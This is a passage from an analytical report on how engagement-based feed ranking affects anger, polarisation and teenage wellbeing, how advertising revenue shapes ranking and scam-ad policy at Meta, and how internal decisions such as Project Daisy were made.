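The Twitter audit gives clearer results on amplification. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger scores followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the opposing side, by 0.17. The ranking made readers both angrier and happier, but the increase in anger was larger. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

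The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they read every tweet instead of scrolling past the ones that bored them. The chronological feed was not a perfectly neutral comparison, because users often find accounts to follow through the ranked feed. This probably makes the measured gap between the two feeds too small.

The researchers also tested a feed based on stated preferences, sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person had said they wanted them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The result might differ with a larger pool of tweets, since people may welcome civil posts from opponents if there are any to show.

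### The 2020 election experiments

Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects during the 2020 US election, when it increased the amount of uncivil content users saw but reduced the amount of untrustworthy content. Academics working with Meta moved a random sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The three-month experiment included more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a George Washington University institute, reports that users without the ranked feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content.

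The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party's supporters and the other party's. They also removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds, a more drastic change than anything the company's integrity staff had proposed for deep reshares. These users saw less political news and knew less about the news afterwards, but their opinions did not measurably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, explains that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

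In a 2024 comment in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had emergency measures against election misinformation in place during the study, so users who kept the ranked feed saw a version that limited misinformation more than usual. The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, because the measures targeted that kind of content. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the ranking Facebook used at the time, but the study can't show that the ranking has the same effects in an ordinary month.

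The experiments also left everyone else's behaviour unchanged. European parties had told Facebook that they wrote more negative posts because the ranking rewarded such posts. Changing the feeds of several thousand Americans would not alter that incentive, so the null results don't count against the parties' complaint. The results are evidence against the idea that taking a person off a ranked feed, or removing reshares from it, will soften that person's politics within three months.

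### Switching X's ranking on and off

There is another possible reason why switching off a ranking has no effect: by then the ranking may have already done its work. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 without X's help. They paid active US users to stay on either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. These are the effects in standard deviations:

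| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

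Only the first four effects of turning on the ranking are statistically significant. Among people who moved to the ranked feed, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

People who moved to the ranked feed also started following more conservative activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed will still see posts from those accounts, which may be why switching the ranking off changed so little. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened in the Facebook experiment. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who had not. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. The difference between the effects of switching the ranking on and off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but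 they could not adjust for personality.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to ranking by engagement. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so popularity clearly mattered. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks X was promoting whatever political content engaged people most, which happened to be conservative at the time. If so, the same method could push opinion in a different direction in another country. But the owner's preferences may also shape a ranking, and the experiment compared two whole feeds, one of which included posts from strangers.

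The better reason for concern about this shift is that a company's choice of ranking changed some users' views of a war and a criminal investigation, although they had gone to X for other reasons or had never asked to be persuaded about politics. Moving towards conservative priorities does not harm anyone in itself, and many people would welcome it.

### Reducing hostility directly

Neither the Facebook experiment nor the X experiment changed affective polarisation, but both compared complete feeds that differed in many ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) changed only the amount of partisan hostility in the feed. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight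 warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Before any reranking, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added flagged posts that suited the participant's politics. Each trial had its own control group and lasted ten days, with reranking in the last seven.

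The researchers asked people to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw less hostility ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with at least three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. The true effects could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

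These results fit the null result from X's own ranking. The trial that reduced hostility cut people's exposure to flagged posts by 91%. Ranking by engagement makes a feed more hostile than a chronological one, but by much less than that, so any effect on feelings towards the other party would probably be smaller and harder to detect. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones. X's ranking may therefore have spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

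A week is short enough that novelty could explain the result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 people's use of Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group of 2,729 kept the ordinary feeds, and everyone else got one of five new rankings, most of them designed to promote constructive posts or posts that appeal to both parties. Averaged over all five, the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, which would have diluted the effect.

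Participants with the new rankings spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The existing ranking on X was evidently not maximizing use, so a company can't assume that a gentler feed will reduce the time people spend on it. The new rankings made participants a little less hostile but had no effect on their wellbeing. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had gained more news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

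### The dispute over teenagers

Rates of anxiety, depression and self-harm have risen among adolescents, especially girls. Lerman notes that reviews of many studies consistently find that teenagers who use social media more tend to have worse mental health, but that the cause is disputed. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise, which was sharp in the early 2010s as both became part of teenage life. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that the associations are small and that teenagers who are already struggling may turn to these platforms more. If either is right, heavy users will be unhappier on average, so more surveys that find this association won't settle the argument.

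In a 2019 internal presentation, which the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Instagram researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that among girls struggling with most of the other problems studied, such as loneliness, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slide is good evidence that many girls believed the app was hurting them, and that the company knew this. But people can be wrong about what causes their moods, and the research did not compare girls who used Instagram with similar girls who did not.

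Meta also began a study in 2020 that came closer to testing causation. According to court filings made public in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. Any such study is weakened by the fact that participants know they have quit and may expect to feel better. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two published experiments in which some people were also happier after giving up social media.

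Even a perfect experiment in which people quit Facebook would leave the role of ranking unclear, because quitting also removes the messages, late nights and comparisons with friends, which a chronological feed would preserve. The experiments that did isolate ranking, on X in 2023 and across three platforms in 2024, found no effect on wellbeing, but their participants were adults.

Lerman proposes that ranking could be particularly harmful to teenagers because pictures of ideal bodies provoke envy and comparison, which hold attention, so a system that learns from attention shows more of them. There is some evidence that short-video services show more content about extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders. This pattern would appear if the feed were making people ill, but also if people who were already ill watched more of these videos and the system responded by showing them more.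 Both could happen at once, and even a feed that didn't cause an illness can make recovery harder.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user through addictive design, a day after a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta over child exploitation. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by Mike Masnick, objects that design does nothing without content. Masnick argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same endless scrolling and recommendations if every video showed paint drying. This argument is fair for endless scrolling but weaker for ranking. Ranking has no effect when every video is the same, but on the real Instagram it determines whether a girl who lingers on one video about dieting will see another fifty.

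### What the evidence would justify changing

The evidence is already strong enough to justify changing the weights for political posts. Twitter users said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, and found them much angrier. A company could reduce the weight it gives predicted replies on political posts, watch the results and restore the old weight within days if the change went badly. Because the change is so easy to reverse, it doesn't require proof that the old weight was polarising the country. The same evidence gives little reason to drop engagement signals from the whole feed, since users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

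The model of impulsive and reflective users gives companies a good reason not to count longer visits in a test as a success until they have surveyed a sample of users about whether the extra time was worth it. The model doesn't show what any weight should be.

The reranking experiments would justify a company in demoting extreme partisan hostility, provided it promised only modest results. The likely benefit is a degree or two of warmth, and engagement appears to fall only slightly. A company could also change the ranking for everyone in some regions and not in others, which outside researchers cannot do, to find out whether politicians and publishers write differently when the ranking no longer rewards hostility. The evidence for moving existing users to a chronological feed to change their politics is much weaker, since this had no such effect on Facebook, Instagram or X.

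How much evidence a service needs before changing what it recommends to teenagers depends on how broad the change is. A service doesn't need to establish what caused the rise in adolescent depression before it stops recommending extreme dieting videos to a girl who keeps watching them, because the possible harm is severe and she loses very little if the worry is mistaken. Replacing the ranking for all teenagers on health grounds would need better evidence. The most useful experiment would randomly assign teenagers, with their own and their parents' consent, to different rankings in the same app for several months and measure their sleep, mood and app use.

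## How does advertising revenue shape what gets ranked?

Most social networks are free to use and make money by selling users' attention to advertisers. If demoting hostile posts or testing a calmer feed on teenagers shortens visits, the company usually sells fewer ads. This gives companies a financial reason to keep ranking by engagement, but the incentive is not straightforward, because losing a user for good costs far more than a visit that ends five minutes early.

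### Revenue as four numbers multiplied

Advertising revenue over any period is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad

A ranking change can affect all of them, at different speeds:

| Term | How ranking can change it |
|---|---|
| Users | People whom the feed disappoints may stop coming back, often months later |
| Time per user | More absorbing posts lengthen visits within days |
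| Ads per minute | Some formats, such as short videos, carry fewer ads |
| Price per ad | Advertisers may pay less to appear beside offensive posts, or more when there are fewer slots |

Meta (2026) reported $59.36 billion of advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026, nearly 98% of its total revenue. The company showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price, which together account for the 27% growth in advertising revenue. Daily users grew by 3%, to 3.60 billion, so the average user saw about 11% more ads. This increase came from longer visits, more ads per minute or both.

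If the other three terms had stayed fixed, 1% less time would have cost Meta about $594 million that quarter. Meta earned about $16.50 per daily user over the three months, or 18 cents a day, so the loss would have been less than a fifth of a cent per user per day.

The true loss would probably be smaller, partly because ad prices would rise. Meta sells ads by auction, and advertisers tend to bid more when there are fewer slots. Roughly the reverse happened in the second quarter of 2025, when ad prices grew more slowly because the number of ads was growing faster, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue*. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because demand for advertising changes for many other reasons.

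Meta could also raise its ad load, the share of posts that are ads. The best evidence comes from FTC v. Meta, in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of holding an illegal monopoly and lost. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook shows no ads to a small group of users, who spend only 7% more time there. If the effect is proportional, showing 1% more ads would reduce users' time by about 0.07%, and Meta could recover most of the $594 million by showing slightly more ads. It must be harder than that, or Meta would already be doing it. The court reasoned that the company was probably showing as many ads as people would tolerate, and extra slots tend to lower the price of each ad.

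On the other hand, $594 million would be too low if the people who cut back were on their way to leaving altogether.

### Why executives care more about retention

In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), Tom Cunningham, a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety, argues that platform leaders want engagement mainly to keep users. He writes that leaders would sacrifice a lot of engagement for more daily users, and that teams have targets for short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure. As evidence, he notes that most listed platforms report their active users every quarter, but he knows of none that reports total engagement.

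On this account, companies rank by engagement because it brings people back. Cunningham says that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% higher long-run daily use than users with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10% more time. His published examples support the figure for time better than the one for daily use. In Meta's 2020 election experiments, the chronological feed reduced time by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test, time was down 3% after ten days and still falling. Neither study reported the effect on daily users, so the evidence for the daily-use figure is largely Cunningham's own statement.

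Wanting to retain users also gives companies a reason to remove some bad content. Facebook demotes misleading headlines and links to pages stuffed with ads, even though both get plenty of clicks. In most cases, its experiments confirmed that these demotions increased long-run retention. When YouTube began ranking by watch time instead of clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later rose.

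Cunningham uses a simple statistical model to explain why. Give each post a predicted engagement e and a predicted quality q, both in standard units. Let ρₑ and ρ_q be their correlations with r, the post's effect on retention, and let γ be the correlation between engagement and quality. The best forecast of r is then:

r = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] ÷ (1 − γ²)

Suppose ρₑ is 0.4, ρ_q is 0 and γ is −0.3. Engagement then gets a weight of 0.44 and quality 0.13, even though quality has no correlation with retention. Good posts tend to be less engaging in this example but bring people back just as well, so their quality must offset the lower engagement. A company that looked only at the simple correlation would wrongly conclude that quality doesn't matter.

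In Cunningham's account, retention gives companies much less reason to limit abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. He groups these with nudity and bad language as "sensitive" content, and says demoting it often hurts retention. A company that cared only about retention would therefore fight clickbait and tolerate a good deal of hostility. In practice, moderation often makes up around 5% of platforms' costs, although he puts the effect of sensitive content on retention at 0.1% or less. He attributes this spending partly to conscience and partly to pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press.

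Meta put retention ahead of immediate revenue with Reels, its short-video format. It withheld Reels from some Instagram users as a test. According to the court, users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. But Reels carries fewer ads than the rest of the app, and TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta went ahead because it was losing users' time to TikTok. Facebook's defence of MSI in 2020 fits Cunningham's account less well, since MSI no longer seemed to increase visits much.

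### More posts from friends, less time

In a 2021 presentation, Facebook staff described an experiment that got people to share more original posts in their feeds. Government lawyer Dan Matheson raised it at the FTC v. Meta trial in 2025. Meta's figures stayed secret, but Feiner, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that time spent on the app fell. Matheson argued that this was bad for Facebook because people who had seen all their friends' posts might not come back, so the company could show them fewer ads.

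Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, gave a different interpretation. People had also opened the app fewer times a day, and their meaningful social interactions (MSI) had fallen. He suggested that they were missing posts they cared about even more, such as those from a support group.

The drop in visits makes it harder to present the experiment as a simple conflict between users and advertisers. It could mean that people were less satisfied, since we might expect satisfied people to return just as often even if they left early. It could also mean that they had caught up with friends and had less reason to check again that afternoon. Without the size of the effects, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

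Facebook also showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. The court reports that time on the app was virtually unchanged in both cases. It concluded that Reels is what draws people to Meta's apps, whatever they say in surveys. Time spent is a sensible measure of which apps compete with each other, the question before the court, but a poorer guide to what is good for users. In a 2021 survey, users had told Facebook that three of their four biggest frustrations involved friends' posts.

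The court attributed the decline in friends' posts largely to people writing fewer of them. The 2021 experiment suggests that Facebook had some power to reverse this, but that users would then have spent less time on Facebook and visited less often.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested whether a platform loses money by showing less abuse. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, who were not told. It hid anything that a model predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic, which was 7% of posts, comments and replies. The other participants saw their ordinary feeds.

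Over six weeks, the group shown less toxic content spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, or 9.2% less time. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, which the researchers estimate cost the two companies about $440 in total. The toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not act on their own posts.

Cunningham found an earlier version of these results odd. Hiding 7% of content seemed to reduce what people read on Facebook by 20%, and he suspected that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. The 2025 draft addresses the dropout concern fairly well, since only 10.6% of participants left during the six weeks, at similar rates in both groups. But the effect is still surprisingly large. If time on Facebook fell by 9.2% and ads seen fell by 27%, people saw about 20% fewer ads per minute, and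 it is not obvious why hiding insults would cause that. The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had far more participants, reduced time on Facebook much less. Removing toxicity plausibly costs Facebook some revenue, but 27% is probably much too high for a company to plan around.

Advertisers could make up the loss by paying more to appear in a cleaner feed, but there is little sign that they would pay much more. Many worried about their brands after Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, and the price of showing a thousand ads there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23, higher than in 2022.

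The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out why toxicity holds attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers then measured how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Profanity made no clear difference, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version.

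### A model of ads and welfare

In a companion theory paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give another example of how longer visits can leave people worse off, in which someone dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments below them. Adding advertising to the example shows when a company would profit from making that person worse off.

Suppose a visit consists of 20 posts. An ordinary post takes one minute and is worth 1 to the user. A toxic post takes three minutes, because the user reads the comments, and is worth −1. With k toxic posts in the visit:

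time per visit = 20 + 2k

welfare per visit = 20 − 2k

The company shows one ad a minute and earns one cent for each. With no toxic posts, the user visits 30 times a month. With two, each visit lasts 24 minutes instead of 20, and the company's income depends on how many visits it loses:

| Toxic posts per visit | Visits a month | Minutes a month | Revenue | Welfare a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
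| 0 | 30 | 600 | $6.00 | 600 |
| 2, if the user barely reacts | 28 | 672 | $6.72 | 448 |
| 2, if the user reacts strongly | 24 | 576 | $5.76 | 384 |

The toxic posts are profitable unless they reduce visits by more than a sixth, from 30 to below 25. The company's interest in retention therefore protects users only if a worse experience makes them visit that much less. Advertisers could also protect users by paying less, but in the second row they would have to cut what they pay by about 11% before the company lost money.

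These numbers are invented, and the survey results suggest that the value of −1 is wrong for at least some toxic posts. If users enjoy a profane post, showing it benefits both them and the company.

The model also treats ads per minute as fixed, but companies choose it. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) describes ad load as the way platforms "price" attention, and Meta sets ad load separately for each user. The court found that Meta shows more ads to people it expects to reduce their use less in response. If absorbing posts make a person less sensitive to ads, the company gains from both longer visits and more ads per minute.

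### Would subscriptions remove the incentive?

Netflix maximised viewing even though it charged a monthly fee, so advertising can't be the whole cause. In a 2015 article that Cunningham quotes, its staff wrote that more viewing was "strongly correlated with improving retention", so they judged new algorithms by both viewing time and cancellations. A subscription service needs an early sign of who will leave, and hours watched are easy to count.

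Subscriptions weaken this incentive, however. In the model, a $6 monthly fee would bring in the same revenue in all three rows, as long as the user did not cancel. The company would gain nothing from the two toxic posts and might lose a customer. Netflix earns no more when a subscriber on its ad-free plan stays up watching until 3 a.m., unless doing so makes that person more likely to renew. Subscriptions remove the direct payment for each extra minute, but companies still use engagement as a proxy for satisfaction.

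Few people seem willing to pay for social media. European regulators require Meta to offer versions without ads, which cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. Fewer than 0.01% of users have subscribed. A court took this as a sign that Meta's ads hardly bother people, but it may also mean that they won't pay for something they already get free. Either way, Meta would lose most of its income if it relied on subscriptions near these prices.

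### The cost of moving first

If a platform becomes less absorbing while its rivals stay the same, users shift some of their time to the rivals. In the toxicity experiment, participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

Suppose someone spends an hour a day on each of two services. If only one becomes calmer, it loses five minutes, four of them to its rival, leaving it with 55 minutes and the rival with 64. If both become calmer, each loses five minutes but gains four from the other, leaving both with 59. A company therefore loses five times as much time by acting alone as it does when both act. Neither would volunteer even then, but a rule that applied to both would take little time from each. A legal settlement could have a similar effect by tying one company's obligations to what its rivals do.

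How much this matters depends on how easily people switch. In an experiment for Meta's defence, the economist John List paid people $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Their use fell by about two-thirds, and much of the time went to YouTube, TikTok and Meta's other app. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent at least 58% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends. The court treated this as strong evidence of competition. But people have to go elsewhere when TikTok is offline, while they might not notice a slightly calmer feed.

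A company that changes its ranking before its competitors do doesn't always lose. The gentler rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge increased time on X, and Facebook gained users by demoting clickbait. Competition can also limit the number of ads. The FTC argued that Meta puts fewer ads on Reels because it competes with TikTok there. So competition may give users fewer ads per minute while pushing every company to favor whatever content users spend the most time on.

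### Scam ads and the revenue guardrail

The link between revenue and ranking is much more direct for the ads themselves. Meta ranks them through an auction based on both the bid and the chance that a particular user will respond, so an engaging ad can win at a lower price. Fraudulent ads can do well in this system because people who click on one scam are likely to see more.

Drawing on internal documents, Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods (full article in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it.

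Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A company would choose that threshold if it thought banning an honest advertiser was 19 times as bad as keeping a dishonest one. Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more for ads. Suppose an honest shop bids $8 and a suspected scammer bids $10, but the auction counts the scammer's bid at 75% of its value, or $7.50. The shop wins unless the scammer bids more than $10.67, in which case Meta collects extra money from an ad it suspects is fraudulent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

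The clearest evidence that revenue limited the correction is a document from February 2025. According to it, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action in the first half of that year that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the responsible manager wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

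The 0.15% limit is not directly comparable to the estimated 10%, because when Meta removes a scam ad, the next bidder takes the slot and the company loses only the difference between the two bids. It could therefore remove far more than $135 million worth of scam ads before losing $135 million. The limit also covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Meta did plan larger reductions, from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Even so, a limit on lost revenue makes the acceptable amount of fraud depend partly on how much the fraudsters pay.

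The threat of fines gave Meta little financial reason to act against scam ads. In one internal document, the company anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, it estimated that the legally riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to the second document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

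A second Reuters investigation, in December 2025, reported that Meta had calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work after "follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish exactly how Zuckerberg was involved.

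## Who inside a company decides whether a harmful metric changes?

A product team can usually launch a change to a feed or app if it does not affect the company's main metrics. If the change lowers one of them, more senior managers decide, and at Meta some of the hardest cases have gone to Mark Zuckerberg. Similarly, the Meta staff who vetted suspicious advertisers could act freely only while the cost stayed small.

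### From a research finding to a launch

Teams have goals that count towards employees' ratings, and therefore their pay. Meta (2023) told the Senate that the goals for people who develop its apps include safety and the amount of objectionable content, as well as engagement. It also said it would not consider an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

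Meta measures objectionable content by prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. In the third quarter of 2022, about 2 in every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Prevalence is a sensible goal for a team that removes hate speech. But a notification at midnight breaks no rule, so it can't raise prevalence no matter how much sleep people lose. A researcher who finds this kind of harm has to persuade a product team to do work that doesn't help the team meet its goals, or persuade managers to change those goals.

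If the team agrees, engineers build a prototype and run an A/B test, and managers review the results before launch. Many changes also go through what Meta calls Integrity Review, in which staff from different departments look for ways a change might be abused. This can stop a bad new feature but offers less protection against an old one, because keeping a feature as it is doesn't require approval.

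Senator Chris Coons asked Meta who decides when a headline metric and an integrity metric conflict. Meta replied that safety was an important part of how it assessed the health of its apps, but did not say who decides. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, wrote in 2021 that executives had hired large social science teams in the belief that knowing what was wrong would lead to change. According to CJR, he said those teams had "run into the power of the Growth and unified Policy teams." Fortune (2021) placed final responsibility with Zuckerberg, whose control of the company one former employee described as dictatorial.

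### Project Daisy

In November 2019 Facebook and Instagram announced Project Daisy, an experiment that hid the like counts on other people's posts. Users could still see the counts on their own. Daisy did not change the ranking formula, but the company judged it by the metrics it uses for ranking changes. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, reconstructs what happened from internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, including the experiment's results.

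The project was meant to relieve some of the pressure of posting and reduce the comparisons that make people feel worse about themselves. Staff also hoped to show that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

These were the main effects on use of Instagram, with margins of error:

| Measure | Teenagers | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | +0.02% ± 0.16 | −0.09% ± 0.07 |
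| Sessions | −0.34% ± 0.40 | −0.28% ± 0.21 |
| Time in the app | −0.19% ± 0.49 | −0.29% ± 0.24 |
| Likes | −1.04% ± 0.40 | −1.16% ± 0.32 |
| Comments | −2.67% ± 1.03 | −2.13% ± 0.70 |

Revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 percentage points). People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer of them. Teenagers liked and commented less, but their sessions and time in the app showed no statistically significant change.

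Instagram also surveyed users. After seven weeks, about 2,700 younger users with visible like counts and 2,800 with hidden ones gave these average answers, on what appears to be a five-point scale:

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
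| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Daisy therefore did roughly what its designers wanted. Young people compared likes less and thought the change was good for them, but they felt no better when they looked at their feeds. In interviews, one participant was pleased that nobody else would know when a post got few likes. Another used like counts to decide which memes were worth reading.

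The company tested Daisy on Facebook only in Australia. Sessions fell by 0.45%, and points towards meaningful social interactions (MSI) fell by 0.8% for comments and 1.7% for reactions. The Harvard paper treats the results for teenagers as comparable to Instagram's, but its tables only partly support this. Younger Facebook users with hidden counts worried less about being judged. But when staff asked younger users whether hiding counts would make Facebook better for them personally, those with hidden counts averaged 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those without.

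The internal research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, while conceding that the decision was "a judgment call". The team relied less on the survey than on "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics". It recommended dropping the Facebook version because like counts were "not a top concern for people" there. That was true of Facebook's users as a whole, but only about 5% of them were teenagers. If hiding counts had made every teenager 0.2 points happier and affected nobody else, the average across all users would have risen by 0.01.

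The March launch did not happen. In a later document, staff set out two options: launch after more research and some adjustments, or block the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released Daisy in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. The company explained that hiding counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

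Making the setting optional was a reasonable response to mixed results for adults but a weaker one to the results for teenagers, since some of the teenagers who benefited in the test would never have looked for the setting. Instagram could have hidden counts by default for teenagers and left them visible for adults. The test gave this some support, because teenagers compared likes less without measurably cutting their time in the app. According to PPC Land, a New Mexico judge ordered much the same thing for users under 18 in that state in August 2026.

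It isn't clear who made the final decision on Daisy. A former Facebook trust and safety analyst told the Harvard researchers that nothing with such implications for advertising revenue would pass without approval from senior executives, "namely Mark". But the analyst worked there in 2018 and 2019, before the crucial choices. The evidence about beauty filters, which make faces in photos look more attractive, is more direct. According to the Harvard paper, court documents allege that Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 plan to disable such filters, although Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and other senior executives supported it. Fortune (2026) reported that when lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about filters at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, he said he wanted to "err on the side of giving people the ability to express themselves".

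### The burden of proof

Instagram could measure how much Daisy reduced activity much more precisely than how much it helped users. Server logs record every session and comment, so the margin of error on daily users was less than a tenth of a percent. Instagram measured the benefit with a survey that had about 2,750 answers per group. If answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the margin of error on the difference between groups was about 0.05 points.

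Suppose hiding counts had made one teenager in 50 feel a full point better and left the rest unchanged. The average would have risen by 0.02, and the survey would probably have missed it, but among a million teenagers, 20,000 would have felt better. Instagram would have needed about 19,000 answers in each group just to bring the margin of error down to 0.02.

A reviewer who insists on proof of benefit will count a gain like this as zero and the lost revenue in full. If like counts had always been private and a team proposed making them public, the same test, read in reverse, would show slightly more revenue, more comments, more comparison among young users and no detectable change in how they felt. This survey could not prove that public counts were harmless either, so a reviewer who demanded that proof would keep them private. Both reviewers would keep the existing design, so the outcome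 depends heavily on which design came first.

Some burden of proof is still reasonable. Plausible fixes often fail, and the survey may have found no change in mood because there was none. But hiding like counts and cutting a ranking weight are both easy to reverse, so they need less proof.

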